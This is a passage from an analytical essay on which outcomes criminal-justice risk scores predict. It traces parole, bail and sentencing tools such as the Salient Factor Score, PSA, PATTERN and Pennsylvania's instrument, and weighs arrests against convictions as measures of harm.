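About 40 of the 169 people with Doyle's score failed. Hoffman and Beck used an outcome "agreed upon by project and parole board staff", so the people whose decisions the score would guide helped define failure. A person failed if, within two years of release, they received a new sentence of 60 days or more, went back to prison for a technical violation, or absconded with a warrant still outstanding. The 60-day rule excluded the most minor convictions, and an arrest alone did not count. When the researchers found an arrest with no recorded result, they contacted the agency that had made it. If they still had no answer by November 1973, they counted the case as a success.

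Hoffman and Beck explained in a footnote why they counted technical violations as failures. Some people in the samples had left prison under supervision and others had not, and only the supervised could be sent back for a technical violation. Counting these returns as failures would give supervised people an extra way to fail. Counting them as successes would give supervised people an advantage, presumably because a parolee who is back in prison has little chance of a new conviction outside. Hoffman and Beck considered the first distortion more desirable "for the purpose at hand". Their reasoning concerned fairness between two groups in a dataset and didn't address whether a missed appointment resembles a new crime.

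Researchers used a different outcome when they later tested the score on 1,260 people who had left federal prison in 1976. This time they followed people for one year and counted a new arrest or a warrant for a parole violation as failure. Yet when Hoffman and Beck chose the score's nine items, they had left out earlier arrests that led to no conviction. These arrests predicted the outcome, but Hoffman and Beck thought it unethical to hold them against a prisoner.

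The most likely reason for the change is that an arrest is recorded immediately, while a court may well need more than a year to convict and sentence someone. A one-year study that waited for sentences would therefore record many people as successes while their cases were still open. Unresolved cases had already been a nuisance in the first study, even though it allowed two years.

An arrest used as a predictor can keep the arrested person from getting parole, while an arrest used as an outcome in a test can't affect that person's release, which has already happened. But the objection still applies, because designers rely on such tests to decide which items to keep. If police arrest some kinds of people more readily than others, an item that marks those people will look like a good predictor, and future prisoners who resemble them will be less likely to get parole.

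### Whether any of these scores predicted harm

None of these scores was designed to predict harm. In Illinois, Burgess promised protection while the parole board was using tables of parole violations. The 1928 study behind those tables had also counted violations, and no earlier version predicted injuries.

The federal case is less clear-cut because Hoffman and Beck claimed less for their score. They offered it as an aid to judging a prisoner's prospects on parole, and the board's guidelines aimed at consistent and equitable decisions. But they also argued that the fairest policy is the one that makes the fewest errors overall. That is true only if all errors are about equally bad. Under their definition, a murder counted as one error, and so did a return to prison for breaking parole rules.

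A score can still be useful for a purpose its designers never aimed at, and one later study comes close to testing this. In *Recidivism Among Released Federal Prisoners*, Hoffman and Beck (1985) followed people for five years. To focus on particularly serious crime, they counted as failures only those who received a new prison sentence of more than a year for an offence in that time. The score still had predictive power, which is the best evidence that any of these parole scores predicted grave offences and not only broken rules.

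This outcome is still only a loose measure of harm. People can get long sentences for large drug sales as well as for stabbings. Judges also give longer sentences to people with longer records, and much of the Salient Factor Score is based on a person's record. The score may therefore have partly predicted how judges would sentence a person's next crime, regardless of the harm it caused.

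## Bail scores, from missed court dates to danger

Bail scores began with a narrower target than parole scores. Defendants seeking bail have not been convicted of the charges they face, and American courts long held that the only reason to put conditions on their release was to make sure they returned for trial. The first bail scores therefore predicted whether defendants would come back to court. Many later ones also predict new arrests, which makes bail the clearest case of designers replacing a target.

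Under traditional money bail, the judge sets an amount, and the defendant stays in jail unless he can post it or pay a bondsman to post it. *Bail in the United States* (Freed and Wald, 1964), a handbook for a national conference on bail, sets out the legal theory. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), the Supreme Court required judges to set bail by "standards relevant to the purpose of assuring the presence of that defendant". A judge who raised the amount because the defendant seemed dangerous was breaking this rule.

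### The Manhattan Bail Project

In 1960 Louis Schweitzer, a wealthy chemical engineer, learned that New York's jails were full of people held because they couldn't pay a bondsman. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Status Report* (1991), he was shocked that poverty had in effect become a punishable offence. Judges could already release people on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return, but they did so in less than 1% of cases. Schweitzer set up the Vera Foundation, whose staff suspected that judges would do so more often if they knew more about the defendants.

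The foundation's Manhattan Bail Project started in October 1961. Each morning law students interviewed about 30 people just arrested for felonies, spending about ten minutes on each. They gave points for a stable address, a work history, family contacts in the city and a clean or light criminal record. If a defendant had enough points and an address where the project could reach him, staff phoned his references. They could recommend release to the judge if the answers checked out. *Final Evaluation Report* (Wilson, 1978), a study of Philadelphia's pretrial services, describes the hypothesis behind the points, which was that pressure from a defendant's community would bring him back to court.

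By April 1964 judges had released 2,195 people on the project's recommendation, and only 15 of them (0.7%) had failed to show up for court. In an experiment, project staff chose defendants who qualified for release, recommended half of them and said nothing to the judge about the rest. In the first year judges released 59% of those the staff recommended and 16% of the others.

The experiment is good evidence that a recommendation changed what judges did, but much weaker evidence that the points predicted who would miss court. Staff recommended only people who scored well, so the 0.7% figure doesn't show how often low scorers would have missed court. The project also sent everyone a letter with the date and place of the hearing, telephoned those who couldn't read it, and went looking for anyone who didn't come, so the reminders must account for some of the low rate.

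No item in the scale was meant to measure danger, although the project refused to handle homicides and some drug and sex charges. The Vera Institute of Justice later wrote that early bail reform had not tried to compete with jail at preventing crime. Even so, more than 60 jurisdictions had similar projects by 1965.

### The turn to dangerousness

In practice, judges had never set bail strictly to secure court appearance. Freed and Wald quote a Missouri magistrate who promised to set bail of at least $5,000 for any "well-known police character", and a sheriff who opposed low bail because burglars might "carry off the county" before trial. Gouldin (2016) calls this use of bail pretextual preventive detention. It also worked badly, and Freed and Wald complained that high bail merely separated "the dangerous rich and the dangerous poor". One Denver defendant posted $10,000 bail four times in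 under two years while facing a growing number of robbery and burglary charges.

Congress sided with the reformers at first. Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill in 1964 to stop federal courts from holding people solely because they were poor, and the Bail Reform Act of 1966 made court appearance the basic purpose of federal bail. But in 1969 President Nixon argued that too many defendants were committing new crimes while they waited for trial. At his administration's urging, Congress passed a law in 1970 that let judges in Washington, D.C., openly detain defendants on the grounds that they were dangerous. Ervin fought the law as an attack on the presumption of innocence.

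Most of the pressure to reduce pretrial crime seems to have come from outside the courts. In 1974 the National Center for State Courts asked judges, prosecutors, public defenders, police chiefs and others to rate 16 possible goals for pretrial release programmes. Getting people to court came first, and reducing pretrial crime came tenth. Wilson remarked that the press, politicians and the public gave pretrial crime the most importance of all.

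By 1981 Chief Justice Warren Burger was also calling for bail laws that took account of danger. The Bail Reform Act of 1984, which President Reagan signed as part of a larger crime bill, extended the idea to every federal court. A judge could now detain a defendant if no conditions of release would reasonably assure both his appearance and "the safety of any other person and the community". Supporters argued that detaining defendants openly was more honest than setting bail they could not pay. The Act also forbade judges to use money bail to keep someone in jail.

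The test case concerned Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family. They offered wiretap evidence and two witnesses who tied him to murder conspiracies. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the Act 6–3. The majority reasoned that detention under the Act was regulation, not punishment, and stressed its limits. Prosecutors could seek detention only in certain, mostly serious, kinds of case, and had to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence at a prompt hearing. Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the government was jailing people it presumed innocent for crimes they had not committed. William Brennan, who had sat on the advisory committee of the 1964 bail conference, joined him.

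*Salerno* did not involve a risk score. The prosecutors based their case on evidence about one particular man. The Court approved detention for a limited class of defendants after a hearing, which is much narrower than rating everyone the police arrest.

### From one "pretrial failure" to three outcomes

Many states also changed their laws to let judges consider danger, so designers had to fit two legal concerns into their scores, and several merged them. Virginia's and Ohio's tools both predict "pretrial failure", meaning that a defendant either misses court or is arrested again. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) reports that in Ohio, 5% of people in the lowest category failed in one way or the other, compared with 29% in the highest.

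Merging missed court dates and new arrests into one outcome raises the base rate and gives designers more failures to learn from. But it can also hide differences between defendants, as two invented cases show. Teresa Cole is 38 and has no car. She has missed two hearings because she couldn't find childcare, but she is rarely in trouble otherwise. Martin Hale is 20, lives with his parents and has never missed a hearing, but the police have arrested him three times this year. Suppose that Cole has a 30% chance of missing court and a 6% chance of a new arrest, that Hale has a 6% chance of missing court and a 30% chance of a new arrest, and that the two events are independent. Each defendant then has the same chance of avoiding both, 0.70 × 0.94, or about 66%.

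| Invented figures | Cole | Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a court date | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of a new arrest | 6% | 30% |
| Merged score: chance of either | 34% | 34% |
| Chance of either if reminders halve missed dates | 20% | 32% |

A judge who sees only the merged score has no reason to treat Cole and Hale differently. But a text message reminder would solve a good part of Cole's problem and almost none of Hale's. If the law allows the judge to consider only court appearance, Hale should be released without conditions. If the law also allows the judge to consider danger, the judge needs to know what Hale's next arrest is likely to be for, which the score doesn't show either.

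The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, gives the judge separate scores for missing court and for new criminal activity, plus a flag for people at elevated risk of a new violent crime. Arnold Ventures, a Houston philanthropy, developed it from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. One of its developers was Marie VanNostrand, who had earlier built Virginia's merged tool. The two scores share some items, such as recent missed court dates, so Cole's record would raise both, though not equally.

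Officials can recombine separate scores when they use them. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) explains that the scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning scores into recommendations. Many use a grid that gives a single level of supervision for each pair of scores. If a county's grid assigns Cole and Hale the same level, its judges again get the same recommendation for both, though they can still look at the scores and the recommendation doesn't bind them.

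Bail scores drifted from predicting missed court dates to predicting new arrests, but they did not drift away from predicting harm, because the Manhattan scale was not built to predict it. A flag for violence comes closer to harm than anything the law students recorded.

Politicians changed the law because of fear of violence, but designers responded mainly by predicting any arrest, and most arrests aren't for violence. The Pretrial Justice Institute reports that crimes against the person made up 9% of misdemeanour cases and 18% of felony cases in state courts in 2018. Since 77% of all cases were misdemeanours, that is about 11% overall. The proportion is similar among rearrests in Washington, D.C., where about 11% of the people courts release before trial are arrested again, but only 1% are arrested for a violent crime.

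### Flight and missed dates

Even the older target, missed court dates, covered very different behavior. Freed and Wald describe two men who fled. Gerhardt Eisler stowed away on a ship and reached East Germany after his conviction. Robert Soblen, convicted of conspiring to commit espionage and close to death from cancer, left the country despite a bond of $100,000. In the same handbook, they mention three defendants in Des Moines who failed to appear, two of whom were in traffic cases and came in on their own a day late.

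Court records usually list everyone who misses a court date under "failure to appear". In *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), Gouldin distinguished true flight from local absconding, in which a person stays in the area but avoids the court, and from ordinary, low-cost nonappearance, such as forgetting a date. Staff at early bail projects could tell these apart because they asked why a defendant had missed court. Vera's staff tried to get a defendant's release restored if he had a good excuse. A formula that learns from a yes-or-no database field can't distinguish these cases.

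The Pretrial Justice Institute promoted risk scores for years before it came out against them in 2020. Its first argument was that courts restrict liberty to prevent flight, but the tools predict missed court dates. Only 3% of people released on felony charges never appear and are still missing after a year. Many more miss a hearing because they lack a car or can't leave work. The institute adds that designers benefit from the broader target because they can claim more success at predicting a common event than a rare and serious one.

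It also argued that the tools predict poorly. For missed court dates, the PSA has an AUC of 0.644, which means it ranks a random defendant who missed court as riskier than a random defendant who didn't about 64% of the time. Chance would give 50%. More than nine in ten people with the violence flag are not arrested for a violent offence before trial. The institute also objected that biased policing shapes the data, and that 73% of counties with a tool used it to decide between release and detention, a decision the institute said should require a full hearing.

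The argument about flight seems right to me­thodologists and lay readers alike only if one keeps its scope in view.

It shows that a score for missed dates is a bad reason to jail someone as a flight risk, but the score can still be useful, because a court that knows who tends to miss hearings can send reminders or arrange transport. The claim about accuracy is also too sweeping. In the institute's own table, 7.5% of people in the PSA's lowest category missed court in Kentucky, compared with 32.1% in the highest. That is a real difference, even though most people in the highest category came to every hearing.

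### New York keeps the old target

New York never made the legal change. State law still ties bail to "the kind and degree of control or restriction necessary" to secure a return to court, and it doesn't allow judges to set bail because they think someone is dangerous. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) point out in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that the law isn't perfectly clear. It also lists factors that judges must consider, and amendments in 2022 extended some of these, including whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, to all cases.

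The city's Criminal Justice Agency, which grew out of the Manhattan Bail Project, still interviews people before their first hearing. Its current score dates from 2019. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, describes how two research teams built the score from about a million arrests made between 2009 and 2015, before the state's bail reform. The teams built it to predict only failure to appear.

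The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) describes a score in which everyone starts with 25 points and can lose some for each of eight factors. Past bench warrants, which judges usually issue when someone misses court, can take away up to eight points. Convictions can take away six more, and a pending case three. The remaining eight depend on how long a person has lived at their last two addresses and whether they have a phone. The formula no longer counts jobs and family, which mattered so much to the law students of 1961. Most of the formula has changed in over sixty years, but the target has stayed the same.

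The score predicts missed court dates well. In *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025) tested it on cases from 2022 and 2023 and found an AUC of 0.796. Of the people the agency recommended for release on recognizance and judges released, 90% attended every court date, as did 92% of those in this group who faced violent felony charges.

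The cut-offs nevertheless reflect concern about danger. About 62 in 100 people who score between 12 and 15 make every court appearance. The agency recommends releasing them if the charge is a misdemeanour, but tells the judge to "consider all options" if it is a felony. At 16 to 18, it recommends release for nonviolent felonies but not for violent ones. Goh and colleagues note that this assumes judges will want more certainty before they release someone accused of violence. Treating violent felonies more strictly is backwards as a forecast of court attendance, because people facing those charges are more likely than others to return to court.

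Judges go much further in the same direction. Goh and colleagues compared the recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

| Most serious charge | Agency recommended release on recognizance | Judges granted it when recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

Judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of the violent felony cases with a recommendation for release. They followed the recommendation in only 11% of cases with firearm and weapons charges, although other research in the state links felony weapons charges with better court attendance. Agreement was higher before the pandemic, at about 44% for violent felonies according to *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020).

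The most likely explanation is that many judges are doing what the Missouri magistrate did and using bail to guard against danger. Goh and colleagues can't prove this, because they had no way to tell whether judges looked at the score, and prosecutors' requests or the statute's list of factors may have influenced the decisions. Judges' decisions also showed racial gaps that the recommendations don't explain. In violent felony cases with a recommendation for release, judges followed it for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. Differences in criminal history, housing and other factors explained some of that gap, but 9 percentage points remained.

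New York's experience suggests that even when a legislature keeps a score's target fixed, judges may not base their decisions on that target. They can ignore the score if they care about an outcome it leaves out.

### What happens to the outcomes a score leaves out

If New York's judges followed a score for missed court dates, they might release people who reliably come to court but commit robberies in between. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem omitted-payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). A rule can look better than human judgement on the one outcome it predicts but be worse overall, because the humans were also weighing other things.

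The researchers tested for this using records of about 758,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They used a machine learning model to predict failure to appear from each person's age, current charge and criminal record, then simulated a policy of jailing people in order of predicted risk. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from similar people whom judges did release. To check the results, they compared judges who had similar caseloads but differed widely in leniency. They could start with the people a lenient judge had released, simulate jailing those the model rated riskiest until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and test whether the model or the stricter judge had chosen better.

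With the same number of people in jail, the simulated policy cut failures to appear by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures. The paper calls these failures "crime", so newspaper readers could mistake the 24.7% for a fall in offending. But the policy also reduced arrests in every category, including violent crime, and it could do this while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

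This happened largely because many defendants at high risk of missing court are also at high risk of rearrest. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested again. A rule that jails such people will prevent some arrests whether it is designed to reduce missed court dates or rearrests.

The finding is reassuring about New York's choice of target, but it compares the score with judges, who made many mistakes about both outcomes. A score for missed dates can predict violence better than they did and still do worse than a score designed to predict violence. Even if the two risks overlap across a whole city, many individual defendants may still be like Cole or Hale. The researchers could also check only recorded outcomes, so for crime they relied on arrests, as the designers of the newer bail scores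 do.

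## Why rearrest became the usual target

Most designers of scores for probation, prison and sentencing also chose to predict arrest, and few said why. But the US Justice Department and a sentencing commission in Pennsylvania had to defend their targets against critics, and the commission eventually gave in. The stated reasons for using arrests were mostly practical, and some were much better than others.

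### Tools for planning treatment

Two of the best-known commercial tools are COMPAS and the Level of Service Inventory, which the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta developed. *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) contrasts both with older scores such as the federal Salient Factor Score, which used mainly facts about the past. The revised Level of Service Inventory added things that can change, such as drug use and attitudes, so that staff could see what to treat. The designers of COMPAS went further and built planning for treatment and supervision into the assessment.

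Both tools predict what Desmarais and Singh call general recidivism, which covers new offences and violations of conditions. A target this broad makes sense for planning treatment. A probation officer deciding who needs a drug programme has reason to care about a failed drug test or an arrest for shoplifting, since either may show that someone is relapsing. Mistakes also do relatively little harm, although intensive programmes can make low-risk people worse by mixing them with higher-risk ones. The Baker Institute's *Predicting Arrests, but Little Else* accepts general scores for identifying people's needs but opposes using them to decide sentence length or readiness for release.

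Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, built its general recidivism score from about 30,000 presentence reports and probation intake records. The underlying study ran from January 2004 to November 2005, which probably explains the two-year limit in the score's target. Northpointe gave no reason in its user guides for counting any arrest.

Edward Latessa's team at the University of Cincinnati did explain why it chose arrest. To build one part of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, the team followed 681 adults on probation for a year and recorded arrests, convictions, probation violations and broken institutional rules. It chose arrest for a new crime as the target, largely because waiting for outcomes later in the process would have required a longer study. The team also said that arrests bear on danger to the community, but convictions do so at least as much, so only the shorter wait explains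 why it preferred arrests.

Some legal scholars object that a choice like this is sentencing policy, which developers make without guidance from legislatures. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a judge may hold charges that ended in acquittal against a defendant, and states have reached different answers. A designer who counts every arrest labels people as reoffenders even if juries acquitted them. Traits those people share then get more weight, so later defendants with the same traits get higher scores, though the acquitted people themselves aren't punished. A judge who sees only "high risk" can't tell that anyone made this choice.

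### PATTERN and the First Step Act

The First Step Act, which President Trump signed in December 2018, required the attorney general to classify every federal prisoner as at minimum, low, medium or high risk of recidivism. Prisoners can earn time credits by completing programmes, but only those in the two lowest categories can use the credits for early release. Congress also required that the risk assessment be reviewed publicly each year and that it include factors prisoners could change while inside. It left the Justice Department to decide what counted as recidivism.

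The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Justice, hired two consultants, Grant Duwe and Zachary Hamilton, in late March 2019. They received the data in early May, and the department announced the new tool, PATTERN, in July. The department's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* reports that the data covered 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015 and included three years of arrest records for each.

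The consultants started from an assessment that the Bureau of Prisons had created in the 1970s to assign security levels. The bureau had come to use a version of it to predict misconduct in prison, and its researchers later recalibrated the assessment to predict a new arrest or return to federal prison within three years of release. PATTERN's target came from this recalibrated version.

PATTERN gives each prisoner two scores. The general score predicts any return to federal prison or any arrest, apart from most traffic offences. The violent score predicts an arrest for a suspected violent offence, a category that includes firearms violations. In the development data, 47% of people had the general outcome and 15% had the violent one. To use time credits for early release, a prisoner must be below medium risk on both scores. Someone with almost no risk of violence can therefore be ineligible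 because of a high risk of arrest for something else.

In its *Public Comment on "PATTERN"* (2019), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, asked the department to predict reconviction or reincarceration. It pointed out that only 55% of felony arrests and 36% of misdemeanour arrests in New York City led to a conviction in 2018. It also argued that counting arrests artificially inflated prisoners' risk. The second argument is weaker because the consultants set the cut-offs in relation to the base rate. For general recidivism, for example, they put the upper limit for low risk at 24%, about half the base rate. The same method would have produced lower cut-offs for a rarer outcome, so a change of target would not necessarily have changed how many prisoners were rated high risk, though it would have changed which ones were.

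The department replied in *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020). It had looked into leaving out acquittals and arrests that never led to charges, but didn't have the data. Some states report only arrests to the federal government while others also report convictions, and the bureau cannot make them report more. It estimated that half of all reconviction data was missing.

This is a strong argument, and the consultants' other work supports it. Duwe's MnSTARR predicts reconviction, and the Brennan Center noted that a Washington State tool for young offenders, which Hamilton had helped develop, counted new adjudications, the juvenile equivalent of convictions. Each consultant had used court outcomes when a state could supply them, so neither seems to have thought arrest was always the better target.

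The department was less careful when it described what the target meant. Replying to complaints that PATTERN neglected victims, it wrote that recidivism always hurts either a particular person or the wider community. But about one in six of the recidivists in its own tables (17,635 people) counted only because they had violated supervised release, the period of supervision after federal prison. Some of these violations were new crimes, but others only broke the conditions of release and may have had no victim. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* likewise describes PATTERN as a tool for assessing the risk of "engaging in crime".

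Critics did persuade the department to drop two predictors, age at first arrest or conviction and whether a prisoner had surrendered voluntarily, because both might carry racial bias. The department estimated that dropping them reduced the tool's accuracy by about 1%.

Later reviewers found errors in how the consultants had built PATTERN. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* includes corrected score ranges for the risk categories and compares the categories with those in a provisional new version. Consultants then worked with bureau staff on discrepancies in some of the underlying measures, according to the National Reentry Resource Center's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*. The official definition of recidivism stayed the same through these reviews. In December 2024, the Council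 on Criminal Justice reported that the bureau still counted any rearrest or return to prison, whether or not a court convicted the person.

### Pennsylvania changes its mind

A 2010 Pennsylvania law told the state's sentencing commission to adopt a tool that judges may use to help evaluate the risk that an offender will "reoffend and be a threat to public safety". A target that counts every new offence measures whether someone reoffends, but not whether they threaten public safety. The commission published five proposals over four years. WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) describes how it started over after advocates objected to the first.

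| Date | What the commission's tool would predict |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | Arrest |
| April 2018 | Arrest or return to prison for a technical violation, with a separate scale for arrest for a crime against a person |
| July 2019 | General recidivism only |
| Adopted version, September 2019 | Arrest that results in a conviction |

The commission already had some unease about arrests when it published the earliest of these, the *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017). It was then reworking the data to remove arrests that minor courts had dismissed.

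The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing tried most directly to predict harm with its separate scale for crimes against a person, which included simple assault. Its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) reports that 11% of offenders were arrested for such a crime within three years. The commission found that too many people rated high risk on this scale were never arrested for such a crime, so it planned to use only the low-risk ratings. These would have helped a judge see when someone at high risk of being arrested for anything, such as a persistent shoplifter, was at low risk of being arrested for hurting someone.

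The commission removed this scale a year later. A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University had reviewed the tool at the commission's request and recommended dropping the scale. The commission also reasoned that it no longer needed the scale to soften the "high risk" label, because it had decided to stop showing judges any labels. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives the rate of these crimes as slightly under 5%, less than half the earlier figure. A switch from counting arrests to counting convictions would explain a drop that large, but the proposal gives no reason for it.

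That decision came from the state bar association, whose delegates had voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the tool. The bar suggested that judges didn't need to see the score if the aim was to get them more information. In the adopted version, the sentencing form simply recommends additional information when someone's score is unusually low or high.

The students also criticised the cut-off. In their analysis, 48% of the people the tool predicted would reoffend did not. The commission raised the threshold for high risk from 10 points to 12, which reduced the high-risk group from about 16% of offenders to just under 5%. It had been classing anyone more than one standard deviation above the average as high risk, and was somewhat reluctant to change because it thought this rule avoided a "political/unsystematic process of picking and choosing cut points". But choosing one standard deviation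 over two is also a policy decision, since it determines how many people the court will treat as unusual.

At the hearings, people said they distrusted the data because unequal treatment by police and courts had shaped it. The AI Now Institute (2019) and a centre at New York University's law school had submitted comments twice in 2018. The commission's response is in the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, which defines recidivism as a new arrest in Pennsylvania within three years "resulting in a conviction" and leaves out technical violations. The commission lists the use of convictions among its steps to reduce the tool's racial impact. The tool took effect in July 2020.

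Pennsylvania could do this because its courts already held the records. The commission used a state database for convictions and ignored charges from elsewhere, so a murder charge in Ohio would not count. The U.S. Department of Justice had rejected return to federal custody as a definition of recidivism because it had a similar gap. Someone convicted of murder in a state court would not count as a recidivist.

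### How good the reasons are

The best reason for using arrests is that the records exist, and this was probably decisive for PATTERN. If convictions are missing for some states and not others, a formula will give higher risk scores to people who return to states with good records than to people who return to states with bad ones. But this reason applies to one agency's files, not to Minnesota or Pennsylvania, and even a federal agency could do more. When Hoffman and Beck built the Salient Factor Score, they contacted the agencies behind unresolved arrests in a study of about 2,500 people. No one could do that for 222,970 people, but researchers could trace a few thousand cases and test whether a score built to predict arrests also predicts convictions.

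Getting data sooner is a weaker reason to choose rearrest over reconviction than it looks. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of a person arrested for murder two and a half years after release and convicted eight months later. The murder doesn't count because the conviction falls outside the three-year period. Pennsylvania's definition avoids this problem by applying the three-year limit to the arrest and allowing the conviction to come later. Designers only have to wait longer before they use the data. The department estimated that it would need to follow people for five years instead of three, a modest delay for a tool that may stay in use for a decade. The delay mattered much more to Latessa's team, whose whole study followed people for only one year.

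Designers also prefer arrests because plea bargaining distorts convictions. A man who commits a robbery may plead guilty to theft, and his conviction record will then show no violence. This is a good reason to use arrests when the target is violent crime, as in PATTERN's violent score, but a poor one when the target is any crime, as in its general score. A guilty plea to theft is still a conviction, so the robber still counts as a recidivist. A general target that requires a conviction mainly leaves out cases that prosecutors drop or courts dismiss. In some of these the person did nothing, and in others a witness never turned up.

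The US Department of Justice also wanted to compare its results with other agencies' and with its own past figures. The US Sentencing Commission, the Bureau of Justice Statistics and the federal courts all rely on arrests after release. The department argued that it couldn't tell which prison programmes worked if the definition of recidivism kept changing. Consistency is a reason to keep publishing arrest rates, but a risk score doesn't have to predict the same measure that an agency reports each year. A shared definition also doesn't make a comparison fair. The Council on Criminal Justice reports a recidivism rate of 9.7% for people released under the First Step Act and 44.8% for everyone who left federal prison in 2019, but warns that the two groups differ in important ways.

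### How many cases a designer needs

The last reason is statistical. Building a formula that distinguishes people who have the outcome from people who don't requires enough of both. Suppose an agency has records on 5,000 releases and sets aside half for validation. It wants separate formulas for men and women, as PATTERN has, and 15% of the people are women. The first two rates in the table are PATTERN's. The third assumes that half of all arrests for violence lead to a conviction for violence.

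| Target outcome | Rate | People with the outcome among 5,000 | In the half used to build the score | Women in that half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest or return to prison | 47% | 2,350 | 1,175 | 176 |
| Arrest for violence | 15% | 750 | 375 | 56 |
| Conviction for violence | 7.5% | 375 | 188 | 28 |

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten people with the outcome for every predictor. PATTERN has 15 factors, so a similar formula would need about 150 such people. The agency has just enough women for the general target, but only 28 for violent reconviction, and probably fewer in practice because the table applies the same rate to both sexes. A small state can't predict violent reconviction among women well with so few cases.

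But the Justice Department and Pennsylvania's commission both had enough cases to fit a formula. The Justice Department had data on 222,970 people. At the table's rates, about 33,000 of them had an arrest for violence and nearly 17,000 a conviction. The commission studied 131,055 people, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*, and even 5% of that is more than 6,500.

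Pennsylvania's problem was that the outcome was rare, which a larger sample doesn't change. Suppose a scale picks out people who are three times as likely as average to commit a crime against a person. If the average is 5%, then 15% of them will commit one and 85% won't. The commission called the number of false positives "unacceptable". Whether that number is acceptable depends on what happens to the people the scale picks out. An 85% error rate is a terrible basis for a longer sentence, but it may be tolerable if the only result is that the judge reads another report.

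As with bail scores, predicting a common outcome makes a tool look better at finding dangerous people than it is. In PATTERN's development data, 73% of high-risk prisoners had the general outcome within three years, but only 30% had an arrest for violence. The other 43% count as correct predictions only because that outcome includes everything from drug possession to a return to prison for breaking a condition of release.

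### The case for reconviction

The main argument for using reconviction is that a court has decided the person committed a crime, so mistaken arrests no longer count as reoffending. Minnesota and Pennsylvania show that it is also practical. Another adult tool, Washington State's STRONG, predicts a new felony conviction within three years, so it also excludes most petty crime.

The Brennan Center's comment goes too far in calling reconviction "more closely associated with harm" without qualification, because convictions include minor offenses such as shoplifting. Pennsylvania's change dealt with the gap between arrest and crime but not the gap between crime and harm, and the commission had already dropped the one scale that addressed the latter. The comment also cites Sandra Mayson, a law professor who had heard from statisticians that convictions might be "too under-inclusive to be useful"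 for pretrial scores. Mayson nevertheless agreed that "any arrest" is too broad a proxy for harm.

Convictions are probably least reliable for domestic and sexual violence. These cases often depend on the testimony of a victim who may be afraid of the accused, or live with him and rely on his income. Suppose police arrest one man three times for beating his partner, and each time she decides not to testify and the prosecutor drops the case. Another man steals a coat in front of a security camera and pleads guilty. If the target is reconviction, only the thief counts as a recidivist. With rearrest as the target, both men do, which is still crude but doesn't rank the thief as the greater risk.

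The developers of VRAG, the Canadian score for violent reoffending, chose criminal charges over convictions because they thought charges contained less error. They counted every sexual assault as violent, even those the law might class as nonviolent child molestation. Some of the people they followed spent part of the study in institutions, where violence often doesn't lead to charges, so research assistants judged which incidents would have brought charges outside and counted those too. This took far more work than downloading arrest records and relied on the assistants' judgement, but it brought the target closer to actual violence.

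A designer could use different standards of proof for different offences, such as requiring a conviction for theft or drug possession but only a charge for assault. That would exclude many weak cases of minor crime without ignoring violent men whose victims won't testify. It would also count some innocent people as violent, so the designer would still have to decide how many such mistakes to accept. For domestic violence, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing recommended a specialist tool, the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, for pretrial decisions in 2020 and again in 2023. According to its *Risk Assessment* page, the commission said that it couldn't help courts adopt the tool until the legislature amended the law.

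## What an arrest record measures and what it misses

Designers mostly chose arrest because the records existed. Whether it was a good choice depends on how closely arrests follow offending, which varies greatly by offence and place. The match is fairly close for murder and very loose for drug use.

### Two reasons for a high arrest rate

A person's chance of arrest is the sum of two terms:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence) + P(arrest without an offence)

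A score trained on arrests estimates the chance that a person offends multiplied by the chance that the offence leads to an arrest, plus the chance that the police arrest the person although they did nothing. Of these three quantities, only the chance of offending describes what the person will do. The other two depend largely on police, victims and witnesses.

Suppose two districts, Northgate and Southgate, each have 1,000 people on probation, and 400 in each offend within two years. Police patrol Northgate heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but only a fifth of Southgate's.

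| Invented figures | Northgate | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 400 | 400 |
| Offenders the police arrest | 200 | 80 |
| Others the police arrest | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of arrest | 23% | 9% |

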